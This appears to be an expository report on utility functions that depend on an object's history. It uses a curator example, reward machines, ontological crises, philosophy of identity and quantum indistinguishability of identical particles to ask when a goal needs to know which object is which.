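# Utility Functions That Track an Object's History When the World Model No Longer Says Which Object Is Which

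## Utility functions that depend on an object's past

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists use utility functions to describe people's preferences, and designers of artificial agents use them to specify goals. The simplest ones take only the present state of things as input, but some ordinary preferences depend partly on an object's past. A museum wants the canvas that the painter worked on and would not accept an atom-for-atom copy. A widower wants his late wife's ring back, not another from the same batch.

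A preference like this requires a history-tracking utility function, whose value depends on what happened to particular objects over time. To apply it, an agent needs a world model (or ontology), the set of objects, states and laws it uses to represent and predict its environment. The agent must also be able to tell from that model which of today's objects is the one that was there last year. An object's track is the sequence of earlier and later appearances that count as the same object. A problem arises when the agent adopts a better world model in which the tracks no longer exist or split into several.

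### The curator and the two stones

In this invented example, a curator agent is instructed to preserve the stone that someone brought into a storeroom on day 1. The stone sits on the left shelf. On day 2 a replica arrives and goes on the right shelf. It matches the first stone in every present property relevant to the example, down to the scratches, but has a different past. On day 3 there is room for only one stone, and the agent must crush the other and sweep out the dust.

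In history h, the agent crushes the right-hand stone and leaves the left-hand one where it is. In history h′, it crushes the left-hand stone and slides the right-hand one to the left shelf. Both histories end in the same state s, with one stone of that description on the left shelf. The instruction requires U(h) = 1 and U(h′) = 0. If the agent's utility function depends only on the present state, then U(h) = U(h′) = u(s), so u(s) would have to equal both 1 and 0, which is impossible for any function u.

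A utility function that rewards a record of an object's past sets a different goal from one that depends on the past itself. A real storeroom may hold physical records, such as labels or catalogue entries, so a function of the present state could reward having a stone on the shelf with the day-1 label attached. An agent with that goal does just as well by crushing the original stone and moving its label to another.

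### Letting the reward depend on the past

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards) have long had a standard remedy for this problem. Their usual model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state and a reward. "Markovian" means that only the present state matters, so an ordinary reward function maps S, the set of states, to real numbers. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) defines a non-Markovian reward function as a map from S*, the set of finite sequences of states, to real numbers, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also describes non-Markovian reward functions as maps from state histories to rewards.

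The examples in this literature are everyday tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) considers a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone ordered it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot learns as though only the present state mattered, it may end up always making coffee or never making it, regardless of orders. A reward for serving food only with hands that have stayed clean since the last wash also depends on past events.

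Utility functions over whole histories are hard to work with, because the number of possible histories is unlimited and the efficient methods for solving Markov decision processes do not directly apply to these functions. So people usually include the relevant part of the past in the state. Thiébaux and colleagues give a small example with two states. A condition p is false in one and true in the other, and the agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. It is enough to add one bit that records whether p has already been true. There are then four states, and exactly one of them carries the reward.

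Thiébaux and colleagues define when a process with enlarged states is equivalent to the original. There must be a map from enlarged states back to original ones that preserves the starting state, the available actions and the transition probabilities, and the reward in each enlarged state must equal the reward for the history that led there. Any plan for the enlarged process then gives a plan of the same value for the original, a result they credit to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. A designer can therefore use either a utility function over histories or one over states with a flag, a stored variable that carries the relevant past. Gaon and Brafman say that a suitable enlargement exists in all but pathological cases.

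Today the flag is often a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state as events occur. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 12-by-9 office grid where the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. Whether the agent has earned the reward depends on both its position on the grid and the automaton's internal state.

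For the curator, let the flag f take the values "left", "right" or "gone", according to where the day-1 stone is. History h now ends in (s, left) and history h′ in (s, gone). These are different inputs, so the contradiction disappears.

### The flag has to follow the stone

The flag f needs an update rule. For the curator, the natural rule is to set f to "right" if f is "left" and the stone on the left shelf moves to the right shelf. This makes sense only if the object that arrives on the right shelf is the same one that was on the left. The flag therefore stores the result of tracking the stone but cannot do the tracking, so this remedy assumes that a way to track the stone already exists.

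In the formal definition, "history" means a sequence of states. Suppose the curator's world model contains only a daily list of what stands on which shelf, and there is a stone on each shelf on both the evening of day 2 and the morning of day 3. Nothing may have moved overnight, or a cleaner may have swapped the two stones. The lists are the same in either case, so a reward function over sequences of lists gives the same value in both, just as u(s) did. Making the function depend on the past does not help here, because the model does not record which stone was which.

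A reward machine relies on a labelling function, which turns what happens in the environment into named events. Parac and colleagues state the general requirement that these labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. For the curator, the label would have to be "The day-1 stone is on the left shelf" rather than "There is a stone on the left shelf", but whoever supplies it must already have worked out which stone is the day-1 stone. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* proposes doing without a separate labelling function, but that would not help here if the states themselves list only shelves and descriptions.

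Mistakes in tracking an object's history also persist. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot digs in a cell that it believes has a 60 per cent chance of yielding gold, but the cell contains pyrite. With the simplest updating method, the robot sets its flag to "gold collected", and the error carries forward because each value of the flag depends on the one before. Li and colleagues found that replacing the yes-or-no flag with a probability does not fully fix this, because repeated guesses about the same thing tend to be wrong together. Similarly, a curator that lost track of the original on the second night would go on to guard the replica.

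Santore and Shapiro (2004), in *A Cognitive Robotics Approach to Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, watched 68 people try to keep track of objects that looked the same in a video-game-like suite of rooms. Some tasks required counting look-alike glasses or robots. Others required following a guide among distractors, and in some runs the guide was a robot with exact look-alikes. Successful participants relied on location for objects that could not move and tried never to lose sight of those that could. Both methods can fail because of false beliefs. People who mistook one room for another generally got the count wrong, and one participant, who had never seen two robots at once, ended up following a distractor without suspecting it. Neither method is available when, for example, a guest at a cocktail party leaves her glass on a counter and returns to find several there.

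The same difficulty arises in video tracking when people's paths cross. *ARC-SORT* (2026), a system for tracking many objects in video, saves each object's appearance from before a crossing and swaps the two labels if later frames repeatedly suggest that each is on the wrong object. Huang, Guestrin and Guibas (2009), in *Fourier Theoretic Probabilistic Inference over Permutations*, treat the problem as maintaining a probability for every possible matching of names to tracks. In their example, Alice, Bob and Cathy enter a room on tracks 1, 2 and 3. Tracks 1 and 2 come too close to tell apart, and later tracks 1 and 3 do too. A camera at the door then identifies the person leaving on track 1 as Bob. That observation is enough to locate all three people, because Bob must have moved to track 1 at the first encounter, which puts Alice on track 2, and stayed there at the second, which leaves Cathy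 on track 3.

That deduction works because there was a fact to deduce. Researchers speak of identity uncertainty in such cases, which Pasula, Marthi and colleagues (2002), in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, trace to objects that lack unique identifiers or whose identifiers an observer may misread. An agent can handle it with ordinary expected utility. If the curator thinks it equally likely that the cleaner did or did not exchange the stones, keeping either one has an expected utility of ½. Security footage that showed what happened would raise this to 1, so the footage is worth up to ½ to the agent. (These figures again belong to the invented example.)

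### When the world model changes

An ontology shift occurs when an agent replaces its world model with one whose basic objects or states are different. If a designer specified the agent's utility function in terms of the old model's objects or states, the function may not be well defined in the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goal.

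De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature. In this model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, he argues, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious how the agent should evaluate a state. One could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. It would also fail for the curator, because an unseen exchange of the stones produces the same inputs as no exchange. De Blanc instead proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old utility function to them.

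He assumes, however, that the utility function takes states as its input. The curator's utility function does so only with the help of the flag, and the flag is the hard part to carry over to a new model. When an agent learns nuclear physics, "carbon atom" has an obvious counterpart, namely a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. "Where the day-1 stone is now" has a counterpart only if the new model also contains something that serves the same function as the track.

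### Being the same and being exactly alike

*Identity & identities* distinguishes two relations that everyday English calls "identical". Numerical identity is the relation that each thing has to itself and to nothing else, while qualitative identity is exact similarity, which two things can have to each other. The replica is exactly similar to the day-1 stone but not numerically identical to it. A thing can also remain numerically the same without staying exactly similar to how it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* mentions a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another but is the same pan throughout. From here on, "identity" means numerical identity, with one exception. Physicists call particles identical when they share all permanent properties, such as mass, charge and spin, as any two electrons do. This report keeps that usage, although it refers to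 exact similarity.

David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought identity itself "utterly simple and unproblematic", since everything is identical to itself and nothing is identical to anything else. He may well be right, but the curator still needs to know whether any object on the shelf today is the one that "the stone from day 1" refers to, and a world model can fail to supply the answer.

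Quantum theory assigns an amplitude to each way something can happen. An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. To find the probability of a result, physicists add the amplitudes of all the ways that lead to it, then square the length of the total. If two ways each have amplitude ½, each alone would have probability ¼. Adding those probabilities would give ½, but adding the amplitudes first gives (½ + ½)² = 1. If one arrow points the opposite way, the total is ½ − ½ = 0 and the result never occurs, although either way alone could have produced it. When something in the surroundings records which way events went, the probabilities add as usual instead.

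### No continuation, or too many

On many readings of quantum theory, when several ways contribute to one result, there is no further fact about which of them took place. There may likewise be no fact about which of two electrons is the one from before. A curator might have an instruction about a particular electron and an old world model that treated electrons as very small stones, each with its own track. If electrons have no tracks, the flag has no correct value. A probability of ½ would then not measure the agent's ignorance of anything, and no recording could settle the question. The crossing of Alice and Bob was different, because a right answer existed and a camera could find it. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether quantum theory implies that particles lack identity, and it is a separate question whether anything follows for objects the size of a stone.

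Tracing an object through time can also fail when every fact is known. Suppose a machine cuts the day-1 stone in half and completes each half with new material, producing two stones of the original form. Philosophers call this fission, in which one object or person is followed by two or more, each with an equal claim to be its continuation. Call the first stone A and the later ones B and C. Identity is symmetrical and transitive, as *Identity & identities* notes, so if A were identical to both B and C, then B would be identical to C. But B and C are different stones, so A cannot be both of them, and neither has a better claim to be A.

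The curator's flag can store one location, but there are now two candidates. More evidence would not help, because the agent already knows where every grain went. It lacks a successor rule, which says which later objects inherit the value attached to an earlier one and how much each inherits. Without this rule, the instruction to preserve the day-1 stone does not settle whether saving only B is worth 1, ½ or nothing.

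## Finding out whether a utility function needs to know which object is which

Many utility functions would be unaffected if tracks disappeared from the world model. A farmer who wants forty sheep in the field each night doesn't need to know which sheep is which. So the first step in carrying a utility function into a new world model is to find out what the function depends on. Two tests help with this, each of which changes the description of a history and checks whether the utility changes too.

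### Renaming the objects

A world model needs labels for its objects, if only for bookkeeping. Suppose the curator's model calls the two stones a and b, with a on the left shelf and b on the right. We can rename the stones by swapping the two letters throughout the history. The new history describes the same events, so if the letters are arbitrary, the utility should stay the same.

The value may change if the utility function itself contains a letter, as in "a must survive". *A realist view on the treatment of identical particles* makes a related point about quantum mechanics, where renaming means relabelling both the wave functions, which describe the particles, and the operators, which represent measurable quantities. By analogy, anyone who renames the stones in the history should also rename them in the instruction. But leaving the instruction unchanged at first is more revealing, because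 a change in value then exposes a label the designer may have overlooked. The designer can ask what the label was for and replace it with a description, such as "the stone that someone brought in on day 1".

Saunders (2013), in *Indistinguishability*, argues that such replacements lose very little. His example is the statement that Buckbeak the hippogriff can fly higher than Pegasus the winged horse. Without names, one can say that there is a Buckbeak-shaped thing and a Pegasus-shaped thing, and that the Buckbeak-shaped one can fly higher. He also states a theorem for any fixed, finite number of objects. If one can say something about them in standard first-order logic without proper names, one can also say it using a predicate whose truth does not depend on the order in which one lists them. The only question left open is which object is the Buckbeak-shaped one, and Saunders thinks that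 question becomes emptier as the description becomes fuller.

### Swapping what comes next

A continuation swap exchanges the later tracks of two exactly similar objects but not their earlier ones. If h(a, t) and h(b, t) are the places of stones a and b at time t, renaming the stones exchanges these places at every time, whereas a continuation swap exchanges them only after a chosen moment. The swap leaves the arrangement at each listed time unchanged, with one stone on each shelf, but each stone ends up where the other would have been.

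Physicists have sometimes treated these two operations as one. Saunders finds it misleading to say, as Schrödinger did, that in quantum mechanics the exchange of like particles "is not a real event". When classical atoms wind around each other and finish in each other's places, something has physically happened. Exchanging the labels on whole paths, however, makes no difference. If N particles follow a tangle of paths, there are N! (N × (N − 1) × ... × 1) ways to label the tangle, and all describe the same tangle.

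For two stones, N! is 2, so each possible course of events has two labelled descriptions. The table covers the night between day 2 and day 3 in the curator's storeroom. Its values are for the invented example and follow from the definitions.

| What happened overnight | Stone a | Stone b | 1 if a is on the left in the morning | 1 if the evening's left-hand stone is still on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
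| Stayed | left → left | right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Stayed, renamed | right → right | left → left | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | left → right | right → left | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped, renamed | right → left | left → right | 1 | 0 |

The function that uses the name *a* fails the renaming test because it gives different values to two descriptions of the same quiet night. The function in the last column passes because it identifies the stone by where it stood in the evening, so the function's value changes only when the stones change places.

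If a camera had filmed the shelves without a break, the arrangements alone would show whether anyone had exchanged the stones, since stones move continuously and cannot pass through each other. We can still use a swap to test the function by cutting both tracks at some moment, rejoining them crosswise and checking whether the function's value changes, even though no real stone could jump like that. For electrons, "stayed" and "swapped" may not be separate histories, because the amplitudes for the two can interfere.

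### Counts, records and tracks

Real exchanges usually leave traces. Suppose a motion sensor in the storeroom keeps a log that normally records any exchange. We can then carry out the swap in two ways, either changing the log to match the events or leaving it unchanged, as if the sensor had failed. We can sort utility functions into three classes by comparing the results.

A count-based function depends only on how many objects of each kind are in each state at each time, so a continuation swap doesn't change its value, whatever happens to the log. In 1900 Planck used this kind of counting to find the number of ways to distribute N units of energy over C resonators. The formula that fitted the experiments was (N + C − 1)!/(N!(C − 1)!), which, as Saunders explains, distinguishes arrangements by how many units each resonator has, not by which units it has. Keeping track of which unit is where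 would give C to the power N. For two units and two resonators, the results are 3 and 4, because the first method counts "one unit in each" once rather than twice.

A record-based function depends on physical traces of the past, such as a log, so its value can change only if those records change. A track-based function changes under the swap even when every record stays the same.

| Utility function | Class | Stayed, log correct | Swapped, log correct | Swapped, log unchanged |
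|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each stone on a shelf, evening and morning | Count-based | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 if the log reports no exchange | Record-based | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the evening's left-hand stone is still on the left | Track-based | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column distinguishes the record-based function from the track-based one. In the other columns, the log always matches the stones, so the two functions look the same.

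The boundary between counts and records is partly a matter of convenience. A log is a physical object, so one could treat the record-based function as counting logs that read "no exchange". Keeping the classes apart is still useful because someone can forge or lose a record, and an owner who relies on records needs to know about that risk. Many real utility functions mix the classes. A museum may want a large collection, good paperwork and one particular painting. If so, the designer should test each term separately.

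### Why the diamond maximizer passes

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as physically possible. He chose diamond because its amount can be defined crisply as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, roughly the time that a clock travelling with each atom would show.

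This utility function depends on history, because a diamond that lasts a million years is worth more than one that burns tomorrow. It may also appear to need a separate stopwatch for each atom. But adding up the bonded hours atom by atom gives the same total as counting the bonded atoms in each hour and adding up the hours:

sum over atoms of (hours bonded) = sum over hours of (atoms bonded)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which atom is which. Suppose one of two exactly similar carbon atoms starts in a diamond and the other starts loose. If they stay where they are for two hours, the first is bonded for two hours and the second for none. If they swap places after the first hour, each is bonded for one hour. The total is two hours either way. The diamond maximizer is therefore count-based, and its utility function still works if carbon atoms turn out to have no identity over time.

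A small change to the reward would alter this. Suppose an atom earns f(x) for being bonded for x hours. The history in which the atoms stay is worth f(2) + f(0), and the one in which they swap is worth 2f(1). These are equal only if the second hour is worth as much as the first. If only each atom's first hour earned a reward of 1, staying would be worth 1 and swapping 2, so the function would be track-based even though it mentions no particular atom. Goals about fairness often have this form. Wanting ten people off work each day is a count-based goal, but a manager who wants everyone to get a turn must know who has already had one.

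An instruction to keep the atoms that were in this ring is track-based in a more obvious way. If a gold atom in the ring changes places with one in a bar of bullion, the ring still has the same shape and amount of gold, but the instruction has failed for one atom. In a world model without tracks for atoms, there is no fact about whether the instruction has failed.

The diamond maximizer still faces other problems when its world model changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an agent whose model represents carbon atoms as objects of type 6, and whose utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to four others. Once the agent learns nuclear physics, its model may have no type-6 objects to count. The natural replacement is a nucleus with six protons, but according to the entry, nobody had a general formula for making such replacements.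 Someone must also decide whether to count borderline cases such as carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons. These problems are all about what kind of thing to count, and solving them doesn't require following a particular atom.

### Owners who might settle for a record

A preference is harder to classify when its owner describes it in terms of tracks but might be content with records. The widower says he wants the ring his wife wore, but in practice he recognises it by the engraving, the jeweller's receipt and his own memory. If a world model without tracks still contained all of those, he might be content, or he might feel that he had lost the only thing that mattered to him.

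The designer can ask the ring's owner about cases in which the track and the records differ. Suppose that years ago someone swapped the ring for an exact replica, engraving included, and that no trace of the swap survives anywhere. Would that be a loss, even though he would never find out? If he says yes, his preference is track-based. The designer can also reverse the case, so that the ring never left its drawer but a clerk mistakenly recorded it as a copy in every document. A forced choice may reveal more than either question. If he could save only one from a fire, would he take the true ring with the wrong papers or the replica with the right ones?

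The result of a swap test also depends on which objects the designer swaps. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines picking up a stranger's $10 bill just as one of your own blows away and lands in the stranger's hands. Neither of you has reason for regret, because money is only a means. He then imagines losing a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of hers, equally valuable in the same way. He doubts that this calls for much more regret than the exchange of bills, even though the dress is valuable for its own sake. A collector who agrees with him would pass a swap test between two of Diana's dresses, but might object strongly to a swap with a matching dress that she never owned. This preference is still track-based, since it depends on who had owned each dress, but it does not single out one dress. A designer who tested only the two Diana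 dresses would wrongly conclude that the preference is not track-based.

Another question is when the tracked history begins. Nebel supposes that scholars find a second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* that turns out to be the work of Averroës. He thinks we would have reason to destroy it if that would bring back the lost book by Aristotle. Similarly, if the widower learned that a jeweller had mixed up two rings ten years ago, would he give up the one he has worn since then to recover the one from the wedding? Someone who would refuse is also attached to a particular ring, but his attachment began later.

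Finally, the designer should ask the owner whether the engraving and the papers would be enough if a later world model implied that there was no fact about which ring was which. If the owner says yes, the designer can fall back on a utility function that uses those records. If he adds that the engraving must be the original one, the utility function depends on tracks again, because someone must now follow the engraving. The designer can offer records that are hard to forge and that confirm one another, but should make clear that these are a substitute.

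It is best to ask these questions before the world model changes. Arbital recommends that an agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of optimising for a mixture of interpretations. It also warns that the agent may have trouble finding its programmers if its definition of a programmer relies on the old model. Surveys and experiments on originals can suggest what most people would say, but they cannot replace the answers of the person whose preference it is.

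### Is "because it is this one" a good enough reason?

Some owners will reject every substitute for an object because they want that particular one, and when asked what is special about it, they give no further reason. Whether a designer should preserve this preference depends partly on whether it is reasonable and partly on whether it is coherent.

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends the preference for a valuable thing you already have as reasonable. He thinks a person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. He argues that if you gladly destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere vessel for beauty. Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things themselves but denies that this is enough to justify the preference. The person who accepts another of Diana's dresses need not be treating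 either dress as a vessel, so Cohen's argument needs a further reason for preferring the one you already have.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers a rival explanation of many of Cohen's cases, which is that historical significance can be valuable for its own sake. On this view, the museum wants its canvas because of what happened to it, and "this one" is shorthand for that history. A designer could then replace a bare preference for one canvas with a description of its history, but someone would still have to know which canvas has that history. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also finds that Cohen's usual cases fail to support his thesis over standard views, but it argues that a case of "Mirrored Histories" does support it for anyone who shares his conservative attitude. That condition would weaken an argument meant to persuade everyone, but it matters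 less here because the designer is trying to represent one owner's attitudes.

For the same reason, the preference is hard to dismiss as irrational. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that subjective theories of rational preference cannot plausibly rule out a bias towards existing things. Expected utility theory requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another, and a preference for one of two exactly similar stones can meet that requirement.

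Whether the preference makes sense is a harder question. Haecceitism is the view that the world could have had all the same qualities and relations but differed in which individual is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) quotes Forbes, who asks us to suppose that a different steel tower stands opposite the Palais de Chaillot in Paris, with the same metal, design, designer and history as the actual one. He finds this close to unintelligible. Hofweber, who is officially neutral, expresses the same intuition by asking whether God could have made a world exactly like ours except that Bush was Clinton and Clinton was Bush. The entry notes that some commentators think Forbes's argument may be circular.

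Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, is inclined to accept such differences. He imagines a universe with two indiscernible globes, Castor and Pollux, one of which ceases to exist. There seem to be two possibilities, depending on which globe it is, and no quality distinguishes them. But to someone living on Castor, the difference is whether she or her twin on Pollux is annihilated. Swapping the two names throughout turns one possibility into the other, so if Adams is right, renaming can sometimes matter. A critic can reply that imagining something does not show it is possible, or that we only think we have imagined two different outcomes. The example also requires a perfectly symmetrical universe. A storeroom has a door, a left and a right, and a delivery on day 1, so the curator can always use a description to tell the objects apart.

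Forbes's objection is also weaker against track-based preferences than it first appears. His two towers have the same history, but the history of the stones in the storeroom depends on whether someone moved them overnight. As long as the world model includes such movements, wanting the stone that was on the left is no stranger than wanting the letter that came on Tuesday. The objection applies where the only difference between "stayed" and "swapped" would be which object is which, as may be true of electrons. One can also accept bare differences of identity in some cases and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who accepts that two twins could have swapped roles but denies that you and Obama could have. A designer could likewise keep the widower's preference about his ring as he states it and tell him that the same preference about one of its electrons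 may not refer to anything.

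## Checking whether a particle's history survives in quantum physics

A designer who knows that a utility function is track-based next has to check whether the new world model still contains the tracks. The hard case is a pair of identical particles that come close together. Suppose an owner wants one particular electron kept in a trap, and that electron has just collided with another. Before trying to work out which of the two outgoing electrons is the original, the designer needs to know whether quantum physics still includes a fact about which one it is.

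### Recognising a particle again

In *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, Goyal (2026) approaches the problem through re-identification, which means establishing that an object observed now is the one observed earlier. He distinguishes this from persistence, the claim that the object existed throughout the interval. We hardly notice the difference in everyday life because most objects look distinctive enough to recognise. When they don't, we can look more closely or add a mark. Goyal gives the examples of using a microscope to find nicks in similar coins and sticking a tiny barcode on each ant in a colony. If neither method works, we can watch the object continuously, as one does with a single bird in a flock.

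Classical particles have no nicks to tell them apart. At any moment each looks like a point, which Goyal pictures as a flash at the particle's position. Seeing two flashes now and two a moment later doesn't show which earlier flash belongs with which later one. But if particles move continuously, an observer can shorten the time between observations until the pairing is clear. This works even for particles that are exactly alike, as long as observing them doesn't disturb them.

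If two particles differ in a permanent property, such as mass or charge, an experimenter can tell which is which without watching them meet. Measuring that property before and after the meeting is enough to tell an electron from a proton, whatever happens in between. This still requires some tracking, because a single flash doesn't show a particle's mass or charge. Physicists work these out from how the particle moves, for instance from how sharply its path bends in a magnetic field, so they have to follow it for a while first.

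In quantum physics, measuring a particle's position changes what the particle does next. Goyal describes an experiment in which electrons leave a heated filament, pass through a loop of wire that clicks, travel through a crystal and make flashes on a screen. The experimenter assumes that a click and the flash just after it come from the same electron, although nobody followed it through the crystal. The evidence is indirect. The flashes practically stop when the filament cools and become more frequent when it heats up, and their pattern shifts in a magnetic field.

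When two electrons collide, measuring their permanent properties before and after doesn't show which is which, because those properties are the same. Tracking them through the collision would disturb the process the experimenter wants to study. In classical physics an ideal observer could always track the particles instead, but here both methods fail. Goyal traces this to a combination of two facts, neither of which is enough alone: some particles are exactly alike, and quantum measurement is not passive.

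In some cases, however, a temporary property such as location or spin can distinguish identical particles as a permanent one would. If two electrons sit in separate traps in different laboratories, we can safely say that the electron in each trap today is the one that was there yesterday. Two electrons with opposite spins can also be told apart after a collision, as long as the collision doesn't change their spins.

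Goyal (2023), in *Persistence and Reidentification in Systems of Identical Quantum Particles*, uses the bubble chamber to argue against the view that identical particles can never be re-identified. A particle passing through the chamber leaves a row of separate bubbles. Physicists calculate its mass-to-charge ratio from the curve of the row, and to do so they have to assume that one particle made all the bubbles. If that assumption were never justified, we would lose part of the evidence for quantum theory.

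How often particular results occur gives us a better reason to doubt that each electron keeps its own track through a collision. A sceptic could accept everything said so far and still insist that each electron has a track nobody can discover, just as the cleaner in the curator's storeroom either swapped the stones or didn't, whether or not anyone saw.

### Adding the two histories

Suppose one particle arrives from A and another from B, and later one particle is at detector C and one is at detector D. This could have happened in two ways. In the first, which has amplitude a, the particle from A went to C and the particle from B went to D, and we say that each particle kept its track. In the second, which has amplitude b, the particles exchanged tracks, so the one from A went to D and the one from B went to C.

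If the particles are distinguishable, such as an electron and a proton, the two histories end in different states, with the electron at C in one and at D in the other. Their probabilities therefore add, and the chance of finding one particle at each detector is |a|² + |b|², where |a| is the length of the amplitude a.

If the particles are identical, both histories end in the same state, so the amplitudes combine before we square:

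bosons: |a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2Re(ab*)

fermions in the same spin state: |a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2Re(ab*)

Bosons are particles with whole-number spin, such as photons and carbon-12 nuclei. Fermions have half-integer spin and include electrons and protons. The last term in each line is the interference term, which is 2ab when a and b are real numbers. *A tutorial overview on the angular scattering models* (2023) writes the rule for colliding particles in the same form and notes that leaving out the interference term gives the classical result.

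Goyal derives the plus and minus signs, which textbooks usually postulate. He starts from the flashes rather than the particles and models them in two ways. In the first model, two persisting particles cause the flashes, so there are two possible histories, with amplitudes a and b. In the second, a single object causes both flashes at each time, so there is only one transition, with one amplitude. He then assumes that this single amplitude is some function H(a, b) of the other two and asks what H could be.

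Two requirements narrow down the choice of H. First, if the particles are so well isolated that they cannot be exchanged, then b = 0 and the first model should be enough by itself, so H(a, 0) must have the same length as a. Likewise, H(0, b) must have the same length as b. Second, two ways of calculating the same amplitude must agree. For example, if there are flashes at three successive times, with amplitudes a and b for the first interval and c and d for the second, the four possible sequences have amplitudes ac, ad, bc and bd. We can combine all four at once, or combine the amplitudes within each interval and multiply the results. Addition gives the same answer both ways, since (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. Subtraction does too, if every exchange contributes a minus sign. According to Goyal, a full set of such requirements leaves only a + b and a − b.

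### Three cases

A balanced beam splitter is a partly reflecting mirror that transmits half the light and reflects the other half. If one photon arrives from each side, there are two ways to end up with one photon in each output: both go through, or both bounce off. Going through has amplitude 1/√2. Bouncing off has amplitude 1/√2 on one side of the mirror and −1/√2 on the other. So the amplitude for both going through is a = ½, and the amplitude for both bouncing off is b = −½. For photons these two amplitudes cancel, so both photons always leave on the same side.

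When two particles scatter off each other at 90 degrees, the two possible histories have equal amplitudes, because the angle from A to C is the same as the angle from A to D. Mohrhoff works through this case in *The One, the Many, and the Quantum*, with one particle heading north, one heading south, and the pair coming out east and west. Bosons come out this way twice as often as distinguishable particles would, and fermions never do.

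In the last case, the particles pass close enough to exchange, but an exchange is much less likely than each particle staying on its own track. The relative amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1 are invented, and they give relative rates, not probabilities that add up to 1 with those of the other possible results.

| Case | a | b | Distinguishable | Bosons | Fermions, same spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam splitter, one particle in each output | ½ | −½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
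| Scattering at 90 degrees, relative rate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Close pass, relative rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

In the close pass, a small chance of exchange makes a large difference to the rate. The exchange by itself would add only 0.1² = 0.01, but the interference term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, eighteen times as large. This term is added for bosons and subtracted for fermions.

*Quantum statistical effects in multi-channel wave packet scattering of non-interacting identical particles* (2016) points out that these differences between bosons and fermions occur even when the particles exert no force on each other, as long as they are identical.

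Spin complicates the table for ordinary electron beams, in which spins point at random. As Physics LibreTexts' *Collision between two unpolarised electron beams* explains, half the collisions are between electrons with the same spin, which never scatter at 90 degrees. The other half involve electrons with opposite spins, which behave like distinguishable particles. The overall rate at 90 degrees is therefore half what it would be for distinguishable particles. The formula in *A tutorial overview on the angular scattering models* gives the same answer. For randomly oriented particles of spin s, it divides the interference term by 2s + 1, the number of available spin states. With more spin states, two particles are more likely to differ in spin, which temporarily distinguishes them.

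### Photons from the Sun

Physicists call the cancellation at a beam splitter Hong-Ou-Mandel interference, after the three people who published it in 1987. Hong, Ou and Mandel used two photons created as a pair. Something the photons shared from their creation might explain the cancellation, so later experimenters have used increasingly independent sources.

In *Quantum interference between light sources separated by 150 million kilometers*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) took one photon from the Sun and another from a quantum dot, a tiny piece of semiconductor that emits photons one at a time. A motorised mount in Shanghai followed the Sun across the sky, and a 50-metre optical fibre carried the light into the laboratory. The team had to remove every difference that could reveal a photon's source. Filters narrowed the sunlight to the thin band of infrared that the dot emits, and optical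 fibres gave both beams the same shape. Polarisers gave them the same polarisation, the direction in which a light wave vibrates. Because the Sun's photons arrive at random times, the team used detectors accurate to about 20 trillionths of a second to pick out pairs that had reached the beam splitter together.

Deng and colleagues measured visibility, the fraction by which detections of one photon in each output fall when the photons become indistinguishable. Perfect interference would give 1, and classical wave theories of light predict at most 0.5. The result was 0.796 ± 0.017 without subtracting background counts, so these detections were about a fifth as common as they would have been without interference. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall from 1 to occasions when one of the sources sent more than one photon. When they gave the two beams crossed polarisations, the drop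 in detections disappeared.

The result seems to clash with a remark by Paul Dirac, which Deng and colleagues quote: "Each photon then interferes only with itself." Here the pair's two possible histories interfere, one in which both photons go through and one in which both bounce off. This happens even though the photons have different pasts.

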